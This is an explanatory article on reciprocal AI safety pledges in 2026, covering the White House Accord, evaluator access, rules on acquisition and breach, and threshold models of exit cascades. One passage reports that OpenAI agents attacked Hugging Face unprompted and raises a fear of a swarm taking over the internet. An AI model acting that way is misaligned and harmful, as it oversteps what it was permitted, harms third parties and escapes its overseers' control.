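# Exit cascades when one signatory abandons a reciprocal AI safety pledge

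## Reciprocal safety pledges among AI developers

A reciprocal safety pledge is a promise by several companies to limit how they build or release artificial intelligence, binding each company only while the others comply. The limit might be slower training, a cap on the capability of new models, or a wait before release. During 2026 the idea spread from campaigners to company executives. The heads of several leading developers said publicly that the work should slow down, and their staff said that no company could slow down alone. By December 2026 the developers had produced offers, proposals and one signed accord, but the public record shows no reciprocal pledge in force among them with written terms for leaving it.

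A reciprocal safety pledge is safe to join because each company's commitment depends on the others', but this also means that if one company leaves, the rest may be free to leave too. The agreement can then collapse even though most of its members would have preferred to keep it.

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) or Google. A *signatory* is a company that has accepted a pledge. An *exit* occurs when a signatory stops observing the pledge, whether it announces its withdrawal, is bought by a company that drops the pledge, or openly breaks the pledge without announcing anything. *Release* occurs when a remaining signatory's obligations end because another signatory has left. An *exit cascade* is a sequence in which each exit causes the next.

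A company released from a reciprocal pledge is free to abandon it, but may keep the pledge anyway, out of conviction or because its customers expect it to. Suppose that developers A, B and C each promise to delay their next training run for as long as both of the others do. A new owner then takes over A and starts training. This releases B and C, but there is no cascade yet. If B starts training because A has, and C, which would have kept waiting with B, starts because it would otherwise wait alone, the result is a cascade that neither B nor C wanted at the outset.

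### Unilateral, parallel and reciprocal promises

A promise is *unilateral* when a company makes it regardless of what its rivals do. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic made a unilateral promise that for 14 days after it trains any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. It may still use the model for safety and security work. A rival's exit cannot release Anthropic from this promise, but Anthropic can loosen the promise itself, as it did with its scaling policy (its published rules on which safeguards a more capable model needs) earlier in the year. The blog Tech Trenches described the 14-day rule and objected that nobody outside the company checks it and that Anthropic alone decides what counts as safety work rather than capabilities work.

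Promises are *parallel* when several companies independently promise the same thing. If one company abandons its promise, the wording of the other promises does not change. The pressure on the remaining companies may change considerably, but any company that also quits is breaking its word and has to explain itself.

In a reciprocal pledge, each promise binds only while the other signatories, or enough of them, keep theirs, so a company that leaves after a rival has left is acting within the terms. A reciprocal pledge differs from a set of parallel promises in that its text states this condition. A joint ceremony or public agreement between two chief executives does not make a pledge reciprocal.

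### Why a company would attach the condition

In the summer of 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including some co-founders and chief scientists, signed a petition for a slower pace of development. They acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" kept any single company from slowing down unilaterally. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. In the two-developer version, each can slow down or carry on. Each would most like to carry on while the other slows, since it then gains the lead. Its second choice is for both to slow, its third is for both to carry on, and its last is to slow alone. Carrying on is better for each developer whatever the other does, so both carry on, even though both would prefer to slow together.

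A developer that adopts safety restraints first can lose ground to its competitors. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had probably given up a large part of a lead of several months. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in October, it warned investors that safety measures could slow its gains relative to competitors. Tech Trenches presented the two statements together.

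Restraint by one company also provides less safety than joint restraint. If the danger is that somebody trains a system nobody can control, one developer's delay postpones only its own share of that danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave the example of a swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being instructed to. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet. Caution at Anthropic would do little to stop a swarm that escaped from another company's computers.

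A company that has promised to wait "only while you do" will not wait alone for long, so a reciprocal pledge removes the worst outcome for each company. The best outcome, carrying on quietly while the other company slows, remains as tempting as before. Each party therefore needs some way to see what the others are doing, which is why verification comes up in most of what the developers wrote in 2026.

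Amodei thinks unilateral restraint has some use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he described a "race to the top" in which recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice and tell the companies they turned down, which then take an interest in the practice themselves. This is his account of his own company, and he gave no figures for it. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answered that Anthropic is also racing to build the technology, and so draws rivals into that race too. Even so, one 2026 promise, to let outside evaluators in, did spread from Anthropic to OpenAI without any condition attached.

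Of that year's promises and proposals, only the White House Accord is an agreement, meaning a single text that several companies signed. Anthropic's June text is an offer, the commitments on embedded evaluators are two separate promises, and the "common limits" from OpenAI's chief scientist are a proposal.

### Anthropic's offer of June 2026

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, an essay on recursive self-improvement, the prospect of AI systems that design and train their own successors. The essay closed with the nearest thing to a reciprocal pledge that any frontier developer put in writing that year. Anthropic wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", on condition that "other developers at or near the frontier also did so in a verifiable manner". Commentators have paraphrased the pledge in different ways, but Lawfare quoted the central sentence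 and Slashdot reproduced the passage around it.

The offer has a second condition: "If such systems existed". These systems would let developers confirm that others around the world had really stopped or slowed, so that a bad actor could not use the slowdown to get ahead in secret. They did not exist in June, though Anthropic said its in-house institute would do research towards them. Rivals' restraint alone would therefore not have brought the offer into effect. Anthropic also wrote "we expect that we would", which is a forecast of its own conduct, not a commitment.

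Anthropic's offer to slow down did not specify how many rivals would have to join. Tech Trenches described the offer as one that applied "only if every rival did the same", and called it a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, since one rival never would. That is stricter than Anthropic's wording, which refers to "other developers" without "all" or "every". In another passage, quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic wrote that a meaningful slowdown would take "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries", which need not mean every lab. The stricter reading is still possible, since "other developers at or near the frontier" can mean the whole group. If every rival must join, one refusal stops the slowdown from starting and one exit ends it. If four companies out of six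 were enough, the slowdown could survive a departure or two.

Anthropic also did not say what would happen if a rival paused and then resumed. The natural inference from its condition is that its own restraint would lapse too, but the passage contains no terms for leaving.

The June offer to slow down or pause depends on rivals accepting it. Fortune (2026) took those rivals to be OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta, and thought a coordinated pause unlikely with share offerings approaching at three of the main companies. By November, Amodei was writing that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", though he still wanted it to slow down. Zvi took him to mean a pause by America, or by Anthropic, that China did not join, and asked him to say whether he would want a pause that included everybody. Until he does, the offer to slow down is more credible than the offer to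 pause.

### Embedded evaluators

Amodei's essay of 12 September set out a three-step plan. In the first step, each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, including desks, access badges and company laptops. The evaluators check whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help to assess both the training process and the finished model. Amodei took the model from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the bank, and wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing to this step now". He called on governments to require the same of other companies, but did not make Anthropic's commitment conditional on their doing so.

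Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would follow suit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. The two promises are parallel rather than reciprocal. One prompted the other, but neither man said that his company would let evaluators in only while the other did, so Anthropic's promise, as worded, would still stand if OpenAI stopped letting evaluators in.

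Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for making any commitment on pace verifiable, and the June offer lacked verification. He reported in November that Anthropic had begun work with such evaluators, but Zvi judged that both companies were stopping short of full employee-like access to protect their intellectual property. METR, a research group that tests AI models, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Tech Trenches noted that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR still saw that evidence, but the public and rival companies did not. A group with staff inside several companies could perhaps vouch for each of them to the others without passing on secrets, but the rivals would have to take its word. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution made a more basic objection in the Los Angeles Times article, that the companies control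 the audit until they settle the measures and publish them.

A reciprocal pledge would belong in the second step of Amodei's plan, in which frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The third step would extend coordination to authoritarian states, especially China. Both steps are proposals. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, while Altman said that OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to address safety. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to the whole approach because a handful of powerful companies in one country would set the limits for everyone.

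### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

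The signatories committed themselves to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that the company fixes any faults;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
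- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest and receives the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that they did not agree on a common auditor or a single method of testing. The Accord concerns how carefully each company monitors its own models, and a company could meet every commitment without slowing development.

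The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", and it has no exit terms. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) each printed nearly the whole of the short text, and neither version contains a term on withdrawal, breach or release. The Accord requires no notice of withdrawal, sets no procedure for deciding whether a signatory has failed to comply, and has no clause that makes one company's duties depend on another's. It says instead that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which suggests that each company's duties are independent. The signatories also said they would act "regardless of whether this is required of companies", but that phrase refers to legislation, not to what rivals do.

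The Accord is therefore a set of parallel promises written as an agreement. One signatory's departure would not formally release the others from their promises, but nothing in the text would keep them from leaving too, beyond the embarrassment of going back on a signature.

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met the companies. CNA (2026) reported the White House's account of the meeting, which lists SpaceX in place of xAI. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and each "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. Outsiders can check some of this, such as whether a company has hired an auditor by the deadline.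 CNA's report mentions no consequence for a company that misses a deadline.

The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in its briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that the regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns. It noted that plaintiffs had already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development.

### Pachocki's common limits

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers commit to "common limits" on development. They would not cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour, and further limits would follow. His example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Altman endorsed the idea. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist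 urges industry limits on AI development* reported that Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it might take effect.

He did suggest a yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and a lower figure means better prediction. Pachocki expected new transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, saw a difficulty at once. Log-perplexity is an average per token, the fragment of text that a model handles as one unit:

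log-perplexity = total prediction loss on a text ÷ number of tokens in the text

Anthropic's models split a text into many more tokens than OpenAI's do. In an invented example, two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. One company's system splits the passage into 1,250 tokens, for a loss of 0.80 per token, and the other's splits it into 1,500, for a loss of 0.67 per token. If companies had to stop when loss per token fell below 0.68, only the second would have to stop, although their models are equally good. Dividing by words or characters instead is a simple fix. Three OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment was not hard and that the company was not making a specific proposal.

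Zach Stein-Perlman raised a harder objection in the discussion under Davidmanheim's post. A developer could probably worsen its perplexity score on purpose while losing hardly any of the capability it cared about. A limit on the first, text-prediction stage of training would also leave the later stages untouched, which provide much of a model's usefulness. He preferred caps on computing power. The choice of measure matters in a reciprocal pledge because it determines who is in breach, and so who may claim release. If two signatories can each calculate that the other exceeded the limit first, both can claim release.

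Pachocki also left open whether the promises would be parallel or reciprocal. He wrote of limits "that developers are committed to not crossing", which could describe either. Whoever drafts the text would have to decide whether one company's crossing a limit would free the others, and as of early December there was no draft. OpenAI's next statement, on 30 November, was broader still. Altman and Brockman wrote that the company would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment. They set no threshold or timeline and named no body to enforce it. If the others did sign up, the result would be a set of parallel promises, and it would be hard to establish that a company had broken one.

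## Withdrawal, acquisition and open defection as grounds for release

If a pledge releases each company once a rival has left, the signatories must be able to tell when that has happened. A withdrawal is easy to recognise because the company announces it. An acquisition can leave the signatory's name in place while its staff and models go elsewhere, and a company that breaks its promise may deny having done so. For each kind of exit, the pledge has to specify which event counts, how the other signatories learn of it, who confirms it and when their obligations end.

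The pledge also has to specify whether release is automatic or elective. Under automatic release, one exit immediately ends the obligations of every remaining signatory, including those that would rather continue. Under elective release, an exit gives each remaining signatory the right to leave, but a signatory remains bound until it uses that right. As worded, a promise to hold back "only while the others do" lapses automatically, so drafters who want elective release have to write it in.

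### Withdrawal

A withdrawal begins with the departing company's own decision, so nobody else has to judge whether it has happened, but it can be hard to tell whether a statement counts as notice. Executives announce plans in essays, interviews and social media posts, and a remark that a pledge "no longer makes sense" could be notice of withdrawal or a complaint. Signatories can remove the doubt by agreeing to recognise only a written notice, signed by an authorised officer and sent to all of them. The departing company must then comply until its withdrawal takes effect, when the others are also released. If it stops complying on the day it gives notice, it has also broken the pledge.

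Like the 2026 Accord, the voluntary commitments that several developers made at the White House in July 2023 have no exit terms. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies stated only that they intended their promises to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. The 2026 Accord has no end date. When a treaty lacks exit terms, international law bars a state from withdrawing unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so, but no such default applies to companies. A company could leave either agreement by issuing a press release or by quietly ceasing to do what it promised. If it left quietly, its rivals would struggle to tell when it had left.

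### Three ways to take over a developer

In a simple merger, the signatory ceases to exist and the buyer takes over its contracts by operation of law. In a *reverse triangular merger*, the buyer sets up a company that merges into the signatory, which survives as the buyer's subsidiary and keeps its contracts.

In a sale of assets, the signatory sells its models, data and chips but remains a company, usually with little besides cash. The buyer generally takes on only the obligations it agrees to. A third route is for the buyer to hire the signatory's staff and license its technology. The signatory then keeps its name and is still subject to its pledge, but it has lost most of the people who could do the work the pledge restricts.

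These rules concern contracts, and a voluntary pledge may not be one, so even after a simple merger a buyer could argue that it had inherited no enforceable duty. The pledge therefore has to specify how any takeover affects the signatory's promise.

### Inflection AI

Inflection AI, a start-up founded in 2022, built its own language models and a consumer chatbot called Pi. It was the least prominent of the seven companies that made the July 2023 commitments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) lists the others as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

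On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired several former Inflection employees. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), Microsoft hired almost the whole team, including the co-founders Mustafa Suleyman, who became chief executive of Microsoft AI, and Karén Simonyan. Microsoft also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property, and paid Inflection and its shareholders to waive any claims over the hiring. Inflection continued under a new chief executive and turned to selling AI to businesses. Microsoft told the CMA that it had no use for the rest of the company, since it already had a chatbot and did not want another trademark or the users of Inflection's chatbot, Pi.

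Inflection never withdrew from its 2023 commitments, and they contain no term on successors or changes of control, so it remained a signatory. But much of what it had promised no longer applied in practice. The model-specific commitments, such as testing models before major releases and reporting on their limits, cover only models more powerful than the 2023 frontier, and the White House text gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. Inflection had just lost nearly all its developers and was unlikely to build a more powerful model. Other commitments, such as sharing information about safety risks, still applied because they did not depend on a model, though Inflection now had less to share.

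The deal gave no other company grounds to claim release from the 2023 commitments, because these were parallel promises. It also did little to reduce the commitments' coverage, since Microsoft had made the same promises. Microsoft did not sign the 2026 Accord, so a similar deal with an Accord signatory would move a team outside that agreement.

The CMA had to decide whether it could treat the deal as a merger, and its reasoning offers a useful test for a pledge. In British merger law an "enterprise" means all or part of a business's activities, and need not be a legal entity. The CMA therefore asked whether what Microsoft acquired gave those activities a degree of "economic continuity". It found that the team, its know-how and access to Inflection's intellectual property let the former staff continue their earlier product plans at Microsoft, and concluded that at least part of the old Inflection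 had come under Microsoft's control. It added that acquiring a team with the relevant know-how might be enough without other assets. It then cleared the deal, because Inflection had not been a strong competitor.

A pledge could adopt the same approach. A signatory would exit when the people and technology it uses to train frontier models came under the control of a company outside the pledge, regardless of what happened to its shares or name. Applying this test would require judgement, which takes time. The CMA reached its decision on 4 September 2024, about 24 weeks after Microsoft's announcement, and a new owner could do a lot of training in that time.

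### xAI and the White House Accord

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, completed its purchase of his AI company xAI on 2 February 2026, according to Nevada records cited in B2B News' *SpaceX absorbs xAI before IPO* (2026). Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the deal, described a triangular merger that kept xAI as a wholly owned subsidiary, with its debts, liabilities and contracts separate from SpaceX's. The deal was private, and TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* (2026) warned that everything known about its structure was indirect or speculative.

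The subsidiary's later history is less clear. In May, Musk wrote that xAI "will be dissolved as a separate company", leaving SpaceXAI as the name for SpaceX's AI products (Mint, *Elon Musk is dissolving his AI company. What that means*). The new name became official in July, according to Moon's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026).

Musk then signed the White House Accord on 29 September. The fan site Tesla Mag reported in *Accord sur la superintelligence* that the company name under his signature was "XAI". The Hindustan Times described him as xAI's chief executive, while Complex's *Donald Trump Signs ‘Super Intelligence’ Agreement With Awkward Misspelling* named his company as SpaceXAI. In December the White House listed SpaceX among the companies that had signed.

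SpaceX had owned xAI for almost eight months when Musk signed, so the sale cannot have transferred the signature, although the order of those labels suggests that it did. Most likely, Musk used the old name for a business that SpaceX already owned, and the White House later used the owner's name. CNA's report of the December meeting gives no reason for the change.

It is unclear which legal entity made the commitment. Musk's post in May said he intended to dissolve xAI, but it does not prove that he had done so by September. If xAI still existed as a subsidiary, the name under the signature suggests that it was the signatory, and SpaceX attended in December as its parent. If xAI had already been dissolved, "XAI" was a trading name and SpaceX was the signatory from the start.

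The ambiguity matters even though the accord has no legal force, because it affects the promise that an independent committee of each company's board will review compliance. A committee of SpaceX's board could question how the whole group spends its money and computing power. A committee of a subsidiary's board would have a narrower view, and SpaceX could replace the subsidiary's directors. The ambiguity would do more harm in a reciprocal pledge, because SpaceX could move the training of Grok, its family of AI models, to another part of the group and argue that the signatory had not broken the pledge.

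### Successor and change-of-control clauses

A *successor clause* extends a promise to whoever takes over the signatory's business, but the buyer has not agreed to it. A stronger version binds the seller, which has agreed, by barring a signatory from selling its frontier work unless the buyer first accepts the pledge in writing. That would cover a merger or a sale of assets. It would only partly cover a deal like Microsoft's with Inflection, since no company can promise that its employees will not resign. A signatory could still promise not to license its models to a company outside the pledge and not to waive its claims over a mass hiring. Inflection accepted payment for both a license and a waiver.

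A *change-of-control clause* gives the other parties to a contract a right they can use when somebody new gains control of a company. Lenders often insist on one, so that a borrower's new owner may have to repay the debt. Whether a sale triggers the clause depends on how it defines control, as xAI's sale to SpaceX shows. xAI had inherited $12 billion of debt from the social network X, and the combined company had added at least $5 billion more. According to Reuters, the structure of the merger avoided any obligation to repay bondholders at the time of the deal. Matt Woodruff, an analyst at the research firm CreditSights, thought the lenders' clause would probably have allowed the sale in any case. It exempted "permitted holders", meaning the principal investor and his affiliates, and SpaceX would presumably count as an affiliate of Musk.

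A pledge with the same exception would not treat the purchase of xAI as a change of control. That is partly reasonable, since the same man decided whether to keep xAI's promises before and after the sale. But rival developers and lenders have different interests. One of xAI's bonds rose from 107 cents on the dollar before the merger to 113.5 after it, because a richer parent made repayment safer. That same wealth would worry a competitor that is holding back its own training. A pledge should therefore define control by who can order and pay for a training run, and should let the other signatories ask a new owner to confirm the promise even if the same person remains in charge.

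If the buyer refuses to take on the pledge, the other signatories should be released when the deal closes. Releasing them when it is announced would be too early, because the deal could still fail and the signatory being acquired is still keeping the pledge. The others may have little time to prepare. Reuters first reported the xAI deal only about a week before it closed.

When one signatory buys another, no outsider gains anything, but the number of signatories falls by one. Suppose a pledge has five signatories and ends if fewer than five remain. A merger between two of them would end the pledge even if every frontier model in the group remained under the same limits. Counting the share of frontier computing power that the pledge covers, instead of the number of companies, would avoid that result. The drafters also have to decide whether the merged company keeps one allowance or two. If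 each signatory may use a fixed amount of computing power in a year, two combined allowances could allow a single training run larger than either company could have done alone.

An acquisition is more dangerous when the buyer has refused to join the pledge. The buyer might accept the pledge for its whole group, which would strengthen the agreement, or drop it, which is plainly an exit. It might also offer to keep the pledge only within the unit it has bought. That would achieve little if staff and trained models can move to the rest of the group, so it should also count as an exit under the pledge unless the buyer accepts the limits for all its frontier work.

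### Open defection and the Vienna Convention

An open defection starts with an act, such as exceeding a training limit or releasing a model before an agreed date. The other signatories learn of it from the release itself, an auditor or a leak, and there is no notice to fix the date of the defection. The company may dispute the facts, or admit them and argue that the pledge allowed what it did.

States have long had to deal with the same problem, and most of their rules are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969. The Convention applies to treaties between states. It does not bind companies, but they can copy from it. Under Article 60, a *material breach* is either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit, or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. In a treaty with many parties, such a breach opens three courses:

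- the other parties, if they all agree, may suspend or terminate the treaty, either towards the state in breach or among everyone;
- a party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the state in breach;
- any other party may suspend the treaty with respect to itself, if the breach "radically changes the position of every party" as regards further performance.

The special rule about a radical change fits an AI pledge best, because a developer cannot slow down in relation to some rivals but not others. The International Law Commission, which prepared the Convention, had disarmament treaties in mind for this rule. A state that has given up a weapon no longer has it against anyone, so if another state cheats, it cannot rearm against only the state that cheated.

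Under this rule, a single party may suspend its own obligations but not end them, and ending the treaty for everyone takes the agreement of all the parties not in breach. If developer D broke a training limit under a pledge on this model, A could suspend its own limit without releasing B and C. Either of them could then do the same because of D's breach, so the pledge could still collapse. But each company would have to make its own decision, and a company that had suspended its promise could resume it without signing anything new.

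Under Article 55, a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number of states needed for it to take effect, unless the treaty provides otherwise. A pledge that copied this rule, and that needed five signatories to begin, would still bind the remaining three after two had left. Companies might not want three developers to hold back while two race ahead. To avoid that, they would need to write in a *continuation floor*, a membership below which the pledge ends.

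### Material breach and repudiation in contract law

Article 60 treats repudiation as one form of material breach. British and American contract lawyers tend to separate the two, which is useful for a pledge because each requires different evidence.

A party *repudiates* a contract when it shows, by words or conduct, that it will not or cannot perform. It can do so before anything is due. In the English case of *Hochster v De la Tour* (1853), a man hired a courier for a tour beginning in June, then told him in May that he had changed his mind. The court let the courier sue without waiting for June. On the same principle, if a developer announced in January that it would exceed an agreed limit in April, its rivals would have grounds for release in January. The statement has to be clear, so an executive's complaint about a limit would not be enough.

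In American contract law, a *material breach* is a failure serious enough to deprive the other side of much of what it bargained for. Courts consider, among other factors, how much of the benefit the injured party has lost and how likely the breaching party is to fix the failure. The injured party may suspend its own performance, and may end the contract if the other side doesn't fix the breach in time. A smaller breach entitles it to compensation but doesn't allow it to end the contract. An audit report three weeks late would probably be a minor breach of a safety pledge, while a training run at twice the agreed limit would be a material one.

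American law also has a procedure for the uncertain cases in between. A party with reasonable grounds to doubt that the other will perform may demand adequate assurance, and may treat a failure to give it within a reasonable time as repudiation. This would suit AI developers, because a company that suspected a rival of preparing a forbidden training run could ask it to let an outside evaluator look at its computing records. The rival could clear itself without publishing anything, and a refusal would be evidence against it.

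### A signatory that rewrites its own standards

A company can also stay in a pledge and change what its promise means. The White House Accord leaves room for this because its signatories have promised "internal" minimum standards, which suggests that each company will write its own. If a company later relaxed the point at which its monitors must halt a training run, an auditor who checked whether the controls worked as intended could still pass them. The company would have given no notice and broken no rule, and it could keep praising the Accord in public.

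The simplest remedy is to freeze the standards by attaching each company's current rules to the pledge at signing. But some rules will turn out to be mistaken, as an uncorrected limit on log-perplexity would. It would be better to allow revisions if an outside reviewer finds the new rule at least as protective as the old. A company that adopted a weaker rule anyway would count as having withdrawn on the day it adopted it.

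The reviewer should compare each revision with the original text as well as with the previous version. If a company loosened a threshold by 5 per cent in each of ten revisions, it might never make a change worth objecting to, but the threshold would end up more than 60 per cent looser than the one its rivals had agreed to.

### Who decides that a breach has occurred

If each signatory may judge for itself whether another has broken the pledge, the pledge needs no institution and a threatened company can respond at once. That works when the breach is public and undisputed. Otherwise, a company that wants to leave need only accuse a rival of a breach, so anybody can quit at will. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of ground-launched missiles, ended in August 2019 after a dispute over an alleged breach. The United States had suspended its obligations that February,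 saying that a new Russian missile broke the ban. Russia denied it, made accusations of its own and suspended its obligations too. The treaty had a commission where the two sides could argue, but nobody had the power to rule between them.

An independent tribunal can separate preparing to break an agreement from breaking it, which a party seeking release may not want to do. In May 1992 Hungary gave notice that it was terminating a treaty on dams along the Danube, partly because Czechoslovakia was building its own substitute scheme. The International Court of Justice held that Hungary had acted too soon, because Czechoslovakia did not breach the treaty until it diverted the river that October. By the same logic, a developer that builds a data centre large enough to exceed a training limit has not yet exceeded it. But the Court did not give its judgment until 1997, and an AI developer would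 be unlikely to wait five years for a ruling on whether a rival had broken its pledge.

The 2026 Accord has no body of this kind, and all its checks are either done inside the company being examined or reported to it. Tesla Mag reported that Musk described the arrangement as grading one another's homework, but noted that the text assigns the checking to outside auditors. Under either arrangement, the other signatories would not learn whether they were released from the pledge, because an auditor hired by one company reports to that company's board, and rivals grading each other would all have something to gain from the result.

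The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, has opened an inquiry into possible unfair or deceptive practices at several leading AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The agency might one day find that a developer had misled the public about a safety promise, but that finding would not release the other signatories unless their pledge made it grounds for release.

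The most promising arrangement seems to be dividing the work among auditors, a panel and the signatories themselves. Auditors with access to every signatory would establish the facts, such as how much computing power a training run used. A small panel, chosen by the signatories before any dispute, would decide within a fixed number of days whether those facts amounted to a material breach. If they did, each remaining signatory would decide for itself whether to leave. The panel could still make mistakes, but a company could no longer release itself from the pledge merely by accusing a rival. The auditors would have to report to the panel as well as to the company they examined. Every signatory would have to agree to this when it joined, because a company already under suspicion would have little reason to consent.

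## How one exit leads to the next

Whether a released company leaves depends on how many others it expects to stay, and each exit lowers that number for the rest. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, analysed the same kind of decision in crowds. He gave each potential rioter a *threshold*, the number of people who must join before that person does, since joining becomes safer as the riot grows. He adapted the idea from Thomas Schelling, an economist whose models of segregated housing gave each resident a threshold for moving out of a neighbourhood.

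### Staying thresholds

Schelling's version, in which people leave, is closer to a safety pledge. A company's *staying threshold*, written k_i for company i, is the smallest number of other signatories it needs to remain. The threshold is high for a company that would lose a lot of business to unrestrained rivals, and low for one that values the pledge for its own sake. A company with a threshold of zero would keep its promise even if every other signatory left.

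Given everyone's threshold, four steps show where the exits stop:

1. Remove the company that has left.
2. Count the remaining signatories and subtract one, which gives the number of others that each of them still has.
3. Remove every company whose threshold is higher than that number.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round passes in which no company leaves.

Suppose a pledge has six signatories, A to F, and a company outside the pledge buys A and drops A's promise. B will stay only if five others do, D needs three others, E two and F one. B therefore leaves, which leaves C with three others. If C needs four, it leaves too and D, E and F follow in turn, but if C needs only three, all four stay.

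| Latest exit | Others left for each remaining signatory | Next exit if C needs four | Next exit if C needs three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | B | B |
| B | 3 | C | none |
| C | 2 | D | |
| D | 1 | E | |
| E | 0 | F | |

If C needs four others to stay in the pledge, every company leaves. If it needs three, the exits stop after B, and C, D, E and F keep the pledge. For larger groups, a shortcut is to find the largest number m for which at least m of the companies left after the first exit have thresholds of m − 1 or lower. The exits stop when m companies remain.

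In Granovetter's own, more extreme example, a crowd of 100 people has thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the riot ends with one rioter. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical. If all six companies left the pledge, commentators would probably make the same mistake and conclude that none of them had ever meant it, when C's need for one extra partner made the difference.

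The average threshold is also a poor guide to whether one exit will lead to others. In the pledge that collapses, the five companies that remain after A's exit have an average threshold of three. If all five had a threshold of four, they would be more demanding on average, but none would follow A out, because each would still have four others in the pledge. After one more exit, the remaining four would all leave together.

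The order of exits also shows that a concession does most good when it goes to the company nearest to leaving. If B were willing to stay with four others instead of five, no company would follow A out. Persuading F to carry on alone would keep only F in the pledge. But thresholds are private, and a company that hopes for concessions has a reason to overstate its own. Even good estimates of the thresholds may be too imprecise to predict how many companies will leave. Granovetter calculated how many people in a crowd of 100 would riot if their thresholds were normally distributed around an average of 25. As the standard deviation increases, the number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 once the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2.

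### Leaders, laggards and unanimity

Counting companies gives the strongest developer and the weakest equal weight, though their rivals would not. Granovetter dealt with a similar problem by giving friends more weight than strangers. A man in a crowd of 100 might be willing to riot once half the crowd is rioting. If 48 people are rioting and he knows no one there, he holds back. But if he knows 20 of the crowd, 15 of whom are rioting, and each friend counts double, he sees the equivalent of 63 rioters among 120 people, or 52.5 per cent, and joins.

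In a pledge, the weights could be shares of capability, measured perhaps by computing power. Suppose A has 35 per cent of the six companies' total, B 20, C 15, D 12, E 10 and F 8. B will stay while the companies that have left hold no more than 30 per cent, and the others will stay while they hold no more than 50. D, E and F together hold exactly 30 per cent, so all three can leave without causing A, B or C to follow. If A leaves, its 35 per cent exceeds B's limit, so B leaves too. That brings the total to 55 per cent, which exceeds the other four companies' limit, so they also leave.

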